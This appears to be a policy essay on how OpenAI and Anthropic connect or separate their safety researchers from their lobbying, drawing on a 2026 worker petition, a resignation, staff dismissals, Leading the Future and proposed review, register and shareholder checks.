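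Researchers and other employees told Curi they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation toward working with states, including on the Illinois law. They have an obvious reason to take credit. A person close to the Trump administration complained to her that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI and that it no longer led on policy. This account is more persuasive because that person had little reason to flatter the researchers. But a White House official disagreed and called the company an incredible partner.

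#### The "Pacing the Frontier" petition

The largest of the letters appeared on July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack. Its signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They were worried about AI systems designing their own successors faster than people can understand or control them. They did not yet ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said the signatories he had talked to wanted the option of slowing down, not a pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

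akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the list saved on the day of its release, shows 1,134 signatories, of whom 267 were anonymous. Anthropic had 533, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. Executives signed beside junior staff. Among them were Dario Amodei and Jack Clark of Anthropic, and from OpenAI Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, Mark Chen, the chief research officer, and Dean Ball, who leads a policy team.

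The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both officially endorsed the petition, so it was not a revolt. The day after its release, Altman told reporters at the Capitol that OpenAI had helped to shape the text and that he had discussed the need to slow AI development with White House officials, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Some researchers went further than the text. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the coming acceleration to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction".

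The petition does show an idea moving from research to lobbying. Jasmine Wang, a safety researcher at OpenAI, says she coined the term "pacing", and by the end of July her chief executive was using it in Washington. The two departments did not need a shared manager for the idea to spread. But agreeing was easy, because the petition imposed no duty on any company and asked for limits that would also bind competitors. The super PAC was a harder test because the researchers wanted a particular executive to stop doing something.

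#### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had signed the petition, resigned from Anthropic in September. He wrote that AI companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). X counted more than 115 million views of his post, and several colleagues who stayed at Anthropic endorsed his concerns.

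A resignation is more credible when the person gives something up by leaving. Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) reports that Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before his shares would have vested. He still had shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, so he kept a financial stake in the industry.

He objected to Anthropic's strategy of building ever more powerful models in competition with others, not to its lobbying. Curi describes him as having attacked the company's safety practices, but he told Axios that he had not seen it compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He feared that it would have to if the race continued. Merging the research and policy departments would not have answered his objection, since Anthropic's founders had chosen the strategy themselves.

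Researchers who resign also give up their leverage inside the company. Coxon could get the world's attention once by resigning, but he can no longer object in an internal meeting or threaten to leave.

### Dismissals at OpenAI

On October 1, 2026, OpenAI said it had fired three employees for mishandling sensitive information. The case included work with an outside organization that evaluates AI models, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026). All three (Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni) worked on safety and had recently posted about the dangers of AI. Balesni had put the chance that AI would kill everyone above 10%. On September 11, Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy to be allowed to say so.

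OpenAI told CBS News that an investigation had confirmed the violations and uncovered a pattern of misconduct (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). A week later the three researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety committees. They wrote that they had followed the working norms of the time and had not leaked to The Information. They also said their former colleagues were now afraid to speak and work as they had before. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), OpenAI answered that the three had committed a "significant breach of trust" and that it had not fired them for raising safety concerns.

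Outsiders can't settle this dispute without seeing what the three shared and what the rules allowed. Companies have good reasons to control information about unreleased models and security failures. Korbak and Balesni had both worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, an independent evaluator. That role requires sharing some sensitive information with outsiders, so the dispute depends heavily on how clearly OpenAI had defined the limit.

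OpenAI had been through a similar dispute in 2024, when it fired another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, after he shared a planning document with outside researchers. He said this was normal at the company and that he had removed the sensitive parts, according to Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*. He also said OpenAI had told him that an earlier memo on its poor security was a major reason for the dismissal.

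There is no public sign that OpenAI fired Wang, Korbak and Balesni over its lobbying or over Leading the Future. But the dismissals could still weaken researchers' influence on its politics. An employee who wants to warn a legislator's aide about a flaw in a bill has to judge what they may reveal, and will probably say less if they are unsure of the rules. In July, Sneha Revanur of the advocacy group Encode AI told Fearn that the gifts to the Guardrails Alliance suggested employees felt able to "flatly oppose" their leaders, but fewer may have felt that way by October.

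The dismissals also show that some researchers have much more bargaining power than others. Losing a scientist whose methods improve the next model would seriously set a company back, but it can release its products, at least for a while, without the researchers who find problems with that model, even though they may be just as skilled. The researchers with the most reason to contest a company's politics may therefore have the least power to do so.

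### Lobbyists against researchers, or executives against researchers

The dispute over Leading the Future was mainly between researchers and an executive. Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave the money, and only he could decide to stop. He is also a technical co-founder who still writes code, so his politics can't be explained by his losing touch with the people who build the models. Employees also complained to Global Affairs and had substantive objections to its actions, including in Illinois. But Lehane had helped with a project that Brockman supported, and there is no sign that he was defying his superiors.

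The division at OpenAI was partly between research leaders and other senior people, not just between management and staff. Chen and Pachocki signed the petition, while Brockman was a founding backer of Leading the Future, a network opposed to strict AI laws. The two positions don't strictly contradict each other, because Leading the Future said it supported federal rules.

Anthropic's researchers and lobbyists also work in different departments. Pho and Waldron (2026) found in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* that the OpenAI employees who donated most had favored Bores and the groups behind him, against Brockman's side, while Anthropic's employees had donated in much the same way as their executives. If separate departments were enough to set researchers against their company's politics, we would expect a similar conflict at Anthropic. A simpler explanation is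 that Anthropic's leaders already held views closer to those of safety researchers, and that people who shared those views went to work there.

An OpenAI spokesperson gave Curi a different account, saying that staff debate policy a great deal but that the company's positions ultimately depend on what its own models can do and how fast they are improving. This fits the company's request for a stronger Californian law after the Hugging Face hack, but it fits the Illinois reversal less well, because OpenAI explained that change at the time by citing national standards, not new technical findings.

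The spokesperson's account allows for the researchers' influence, since lobbyists can learn what the technology is doing only from people who work on it, but it leaves out politics. Sources close to the companies told Curi that executives had also adapted to public hostility toward AI, and had begun trying to shape regulation once they thought it inevitable. Executives could have made the same changes for these reasons even if no researcher had spoken up.

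The donors and signatories are a small and unrepresentative part of the workforce. One person gave more than 90% of the roughly $215,000 that OpenAI employees donated to the Guardrails Alliance. The petition launched with signatures from 330 OpenAI employees, about 7% of the company's 4,500 staff, and the total later reached 394, or about 9%. Most of the staff have not publicly taken a side. Employees who think regulation would harm the company have less reason to organize a letter, and some who want more regulation may be afraid to sign one.

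## Ways to connect lobbying with research, and their costs

In June 2026 OpenAI announced a policy team that could bring knowledge of AI's most serious risks into its lobbying. The team's public work so far consists of essays and a lecture, and Global Affairs still announces the company's positions on bills. A company could connect researchers with lobbyists more directly, but the lobbyists could then influence the research as well. An OpenAI economist left in 2025 after warning of a similar problem.

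### OpenAI's Strategic Futures team

In August, Ball (2026) explained in *Introducing Intelligence Age* that his new team, Strategic Futures, studies how a free society should change so that people keep their rights and influence once AI can do most work. Ball argued that rulers have always needed many people to cooperate as soldiers, officials and taxpayers, and that this gave ordinary people some power over them. If machines could fight, administer and produce the state's revenue, rulers might no longer need that cooperation, and people could lose their influence even if elections continued. Ball considers this kind of danger the most serious in the long run, though he also mentions AI systems that escape human control.

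Most of his principles favor light regulation. He wants collective action against AI's risks to be as narrow and modest as possible, and he wants people to be free to use AI anonymously in many settings. But he thinks an AI system's actions should be traceable to a responsible person or organization when they could injure bystanders. A safety researcher who wanted OpenAI to support a stricter bill couldn't assume that Ball would take her side.

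The team's original remit sounded closer to lobbying. Ball said he would shape the company's frontier policy and its internal governance, according to Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026). He reports to Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, so he can take an objection straight to a senior executive. Kwon welcomed the prospect of disagreement and said OpenAI would be better for having Ball "pressure-test and shape our thinking". But Kwon signed the letter against SB 1047, so he is hardly a neutral judge of whether the company's lobbying has been too hostile to safety laws.

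People other than Ball have presented OpenAI's main policy proposals. The company published a blueprint for a federal framework on June 2, before Ball's hiring became public. In September, Lehane (2026) called for mandatory national safety rules in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* and announced the company's support for further state legislation. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, the national rules would include testing before release, independent assessment and incident reporting. Lehane's department also prepared the "speed limits" that VandeHei and Allen described in November.

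Ball may have influenced these proposals privately. In a lecture at Harvard in October, he rejected what he called the AI industry's "silent consensus" that machines will inevitably take over running society, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). Five weeks later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The themes are similar, but Lehane had also been talking about human control, and the Hugging Face hack in July gave everyone at OpenAI a reason to think about it.

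The team's visible output is small. The blog's index page, OpenAI's *Intelligence Age*, listed three posts by November 10, and Ball published the text of his lecture there on November 18. Two of these four posts are Ball's. The other two belong to a series on the economy, and at least one of them, *The future of the firm*, is by Asirvatham and Mokski, who say they manage teams of their own. Ball and his fellow contributors say they speak for themselves, not for OpenAI. This lets them write more freely, but a legislator can't treat what they write as a commitment by the company.

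### Four designs inside a company

Separation can explain a company's inconsistent politics only if a distinct unit runs the lobbying, its staff differ from the company's leaders in knowledge, interests or beliefs, executives don't check its positions closely, and executives mean what the company professes. Strategic Futures could narrow the gap in knowledge and help executives check lobbying positions, provided that lobbyists and executives consult it. Other designs would make consultation harder to avoid.

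#### Review by safety researchers before submission

Under this design, a lobbyist would send a named researcher the bill, the draft position and a deadline. The researcher would answer a few set questions in writing: whether the bill covers a danger the company's own tests have found, whether the draft position contradicts anything the company has published, and whether the company could do what the bill requires. If the researcher and the lobbyist disagreed, an executive would decide and record the reason. A major amendment would restart the process.

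Such a review mainly addresses executives' failure to check, because they can read a page of comments quickly. It also gives lobbyists knowledge they may lack. Executives who prefer the weaker position could still choose it, but they could no longer say they hadn't been told about the conflict.

OpenAI had nine weeks for such a review of Illinois's SB 3444 before it testified. There will be less time in an emergency, and Ball told his Harvard audience that he expects much of frontier AI governance to "be built in a state of crisis". That is a good reason to name the reviewers in advance.

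In its statement, OpenAI says that it relies on technical input, but not whether researchers must see a position before it goes out. It isn't publicly clear whether any frontier developer requires this.

The US government has used a similar system for decades. Federal agencies send draft testimony and views on bills to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which passes them to other interested agencies and then clears a final version. The process catches contradictions, but it also gives the OMB power over what experts say. In 1989 the NASA climate scientist James Hansen told a Senate subcommittee that the OMB had changed his written testimony to make his conclusions about global warming seem less certain. A company that adopts such a review should therefore specify who may edit whose text.

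#### A shared manager

Putting researchers and lobbyists under one manager makes it easier to check the company's lobbying against its research, but it also makes the lobbying unit less distinct. Anthropic reportedly had this arrangement for some of its researchers until March 2026, and Microsoft has a partial version.

The design depends heavily on one person. A manager whose success depends on winning political fights may start asking researchers for politically useful findings, and the researchers would have no separate superior to complain to. The design also tends to reach only researchers who work on policy-related questions. Moving all of a company's safety researchers under a policy chief would take them away from the engineers whose models they study.

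#### Researchers who brief lawmakers directly

A company could let legislators' offices request a briefing from a researcher. The researcher would explain test results and answer technical questions, while lobbyists would still present the company's position on the bill. Legislators would then not have to depend on lobbyists for technical knowledge. They could also notice contradictions, for example if a researcher described a danger and a lobbyist opposed testing for it.

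Leaders with a research background already brief lawmakers. In July 2023 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned a Senate subcommittee that within two or three years AI might help many more people carry out biological attacks. It is less clear how often junior researchers brief lawmakers, though some at OpenAI seem to do it or expect to.

Researchers would need written rules on what they may disclose and whether they may say they disagree with their employer. After the dismissals at OpenAI in October 2026, few of its researchers would want to rely on an informal understanding.

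#### A published register of positions with reasons

A company could keep a public list of the safety bills it has lobbied on. Each entry would give the company's position on the main provisions, its reasons, the amendments it requested, the date and the executive who approved it. When the position changed, the company would add a new entry and leave the old one visible.

A register would make checking easier for everyone, including the company's own researchers. It would also help outsiders judge whether executives mean what the company says, because it would list a stated preference for "a federal law of similar strength" next to the company's record on actual federal bills.

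A register of lobbying positions is more useful when it lists them by provision. In Illinois, OpenAI supported SB 3444 and later said it had been silent on the bill's liability shield. A register with a line for each main provision, instead of a single "support" for the whole bill, would have made the company say in April whether it wanted the shield.

OpenAI and Anthropic publish parts of such a register. Anthropic released its letters on SB 1047, and Lehane's September post announced positions on bills and gave reasons. But companies choose which positions to announce. A full register would also include requests made privately to a legislator's staff. Companies would resist publishing those requests because doing so would reveal what they might concede.

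### Checks from outside

Shareholders can ask a company to compare its lobbying with its stated commitments. Investors have tried this most often on climate policy, where many companies endorsed the Paris Agreement while their trade associations fought laws to carry it out. Typically an investor proposes that the company publish a report, and shareholders hold an advisory vote on the proposal. Such proposals won about 53% of the vote at Chevron in 2020 and about 64% at ExxonMobil in 2021.

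The requests have changed some companies' behavior, mostly toward their trade associations. BHP, a mining company, reviewed its memberships after a shareholder campaign in 2017 and left the World Coal Association the next year. In 2019 Shell reviewed 19 associations and left one, the American Fuel & Petrochemical Manufacturers, over climate policy. It found some disagreement with nine others, including the American Petroleum Institute, but stayed in them. It is less clear whether such reports changed what the companies' own lobbyists asked for, and a company that writes its own report also decides what counts as a contradiction.

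The same method would work for AI companies' trade associations. A report on SB 1047, for example, would have required Anthropic to explain why it stayed in TechNet, which opposed the bill.

Shareholders have less power over the leading AI developers than over oil companies. Alphabet's founders and Meta's chief executive control most of the votes at their companies and can defeat any proposal. Microsoft has no controlling shareholder. The Next Web reported that OpenAI was preparing for a stock-market listing in June 2026. Public shareholders could put such questions to OpenAI, but their influence would depend on how the company distributed voting rights.

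Scorecards don't need a company's consent. The Future of Life Institute lists the positions of several AI developers on the EU's AI Act, SB 1047, SB 53, the RAISE Act and federal preemption, including positions they lobbied for through trade associations. It found that Meta had opposed the RAISE Act through three groups, which a search for letters signed by Meta would have missed.

A scorecard that relies on public positions can make a quiet opponent look neutral, as this one did with OpenAI on SB 53. It can also present an owner's view as the company's. The institute's only entry for xAI on American bills is a post on X in which Elon Musk supported SB 1047.

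On climate policy, the research group InfluenceMap reduces this problem by collecting consultation responses, letters and other evidence of lobbying, and grading each company from A+ to F. Investors use the grades to help decide which companies to press. The grades alone can't make a company change, so they probably work best together with shareholder votes.

Outsiders can also examine a single proposal closely. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, went through OpenAI's June blueprint provision by provision. A legislator can learn more from such a review than from a grade, but the review takes much longer and covers only what the company chose to publish.

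Wider disclosure laws would give scorecards better evidence. Iowa, unlike the federal government, requires lobbyists to declare whether their clients are for, against or undecided on each bill, and Illinois publishes slips on which witnesses mark whether they support or oppose a bill. Political scientists have used such records to study who lobbies for and against what. But neither state's form would have shown whether OpenAI wanted the liability shield in SB 3444, because a declaration covers the whole bill.

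### The case for separation

Researchers may misjudge politics. Someone who knows how a model could help make a pathogen may not know that a governor will veto the strictest bill, or that a weaker one could pass this year and be strengthened later. If safety researchers who disliked Anthropic's first letter on SB 1047 had made the final decision, the company might have supported the stricter text and lost its influence over the amendments. But Newsom vetoed even the weakened bill, so we can't tell whether political judgment achieved more than the researchers' preferred approach would have.

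A company also needs to present a single position in negotiations. Suppose a lobbyist tells a bill's sponsor that the company will accept yearly audits but not quarterly ones, and a researcher tells the same sponsor that quarterly audits would be easy. The sponsor will ask for quarterly audits, and nobody will believe the next limit the lobbyist names. The sponsor may also hesitate to make a concession in return for the company's support if employees could force the company to withdraw that support.

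People close to government complain about this, as in the remark to Curi that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI. But that complaint is partly about the position OpenAI reached, and an official who wanted stricter rules might have welcomed the researchers' influence.

Keeping researchers out of lobbying doesn't guarantee that a company will speak with one voice. As Stan points out, Lehane was promoting state laws while OpenAI's president was helping to fund a super PAC that wanted Congress to override them. Safety researchers didn't cause that inconsistency. The need for one voice is a better argument against uncontrolled public dissent than against private review, because a lobbyist can hear a researcher's objections privately and still be the only person who negotiates.

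### Research bent to advocacy

The dispute over OpenAI's economic research shows what can go wrong when research and advocacy are too closely connected. The economic research team had been part of AGI Readiness, a group under Miles Brundage that studied whether the company and the world were prepared for human-level AI. When Brundage left in October 2024, OpenAI disbanded the group, and the economists moved under the new chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, as Fortune (2024) reported. OpenAI (2024) filed its announcement of Chatterji's appointment under Global Affairs, which suggests a link with the lobbying department but doesn't establish whom he reported to.

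Tom Cunningham, an economist on the team, left in September 2025. In December, WIRED reported that his farewell message described a tension between doing serious research and serving as a "de facto advocacy arm" of the company. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025) relays WIRED's account, which relied on anonymous sources. Those sources said that at least one other economist had also left and that OpenAI had grown more reluctant to publish findings about harms such as job losses. Landymore's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth* reports a similar complaint from an outside economist who had worked with the company.

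Landymore's title goes further than Cunningham's quoted words, which describe a tension rather than a cover-up. But Brundage, who had run policy research, also said when he left that it had become hard to publish on the topics he cared about. Daniel Kokotajlo had earlier complained about safety research, so at least three former employees from different parts of the company have now described something similar.

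OpenAI denied suppressing research. Its spokesperson, Rob Friedlander, told WIRED that the company had expanded its economic research since hiring Chatterji and that the team did rigorous work on disruption as well as benefits. His reply does not fully answer the complaint, because a team can publish more papers while avoiding certain findings.

After Cunningham left, Kwon responded in an internal message that OpenAI should not avoid hard subjects, but that a company that puts AI into the world is "expected to take agency for the outcomes" and should build solutions as well as publish. A company that finds evidence of job losses should try to do something about them, but if it delays the paper until it has a solution, the public may not learn about the problem in time. Kwon is now Ball's manager, so the independence of Strategic Futures depends partly on whether he meant that OpenAI should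 work on solutions while it publishes or that it should wait to publish until it has them.

Close ties with lobbying can also discredit research that nobody has distorted. Amodei has repeatedly warned that AI could automate many white-collar jobs, an unflattering claim about his own product. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, still accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to eWeek. Such accusations become easier to make as a company's researchers work more closely with its lobbyists.

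A company could reduce the danger by letting researchers comment on lobbying positions but barring lobbyists from editing, delaying or commissioning research findings. Someone would still have to check papers for security risks and trade secrets, preferably a person outside Global Affairs with a fixed deadline. Economists' pay and promotion should not depend on whether lobbyists find their work useful. That rule could be hard to apply at OpenAI, which has advertised for economists to produce "policy-relevant outputs", including briefings and academic papers.

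Even with such rules, employees may avoid an awkward question without anyone telling them to. Outside researchers with access to the same data could ask it instead. OpenAI's Economic Research Exchange supports independent projects by outside economists, but they work with support from the team Cunningham left, so the exchange is only a partial check.
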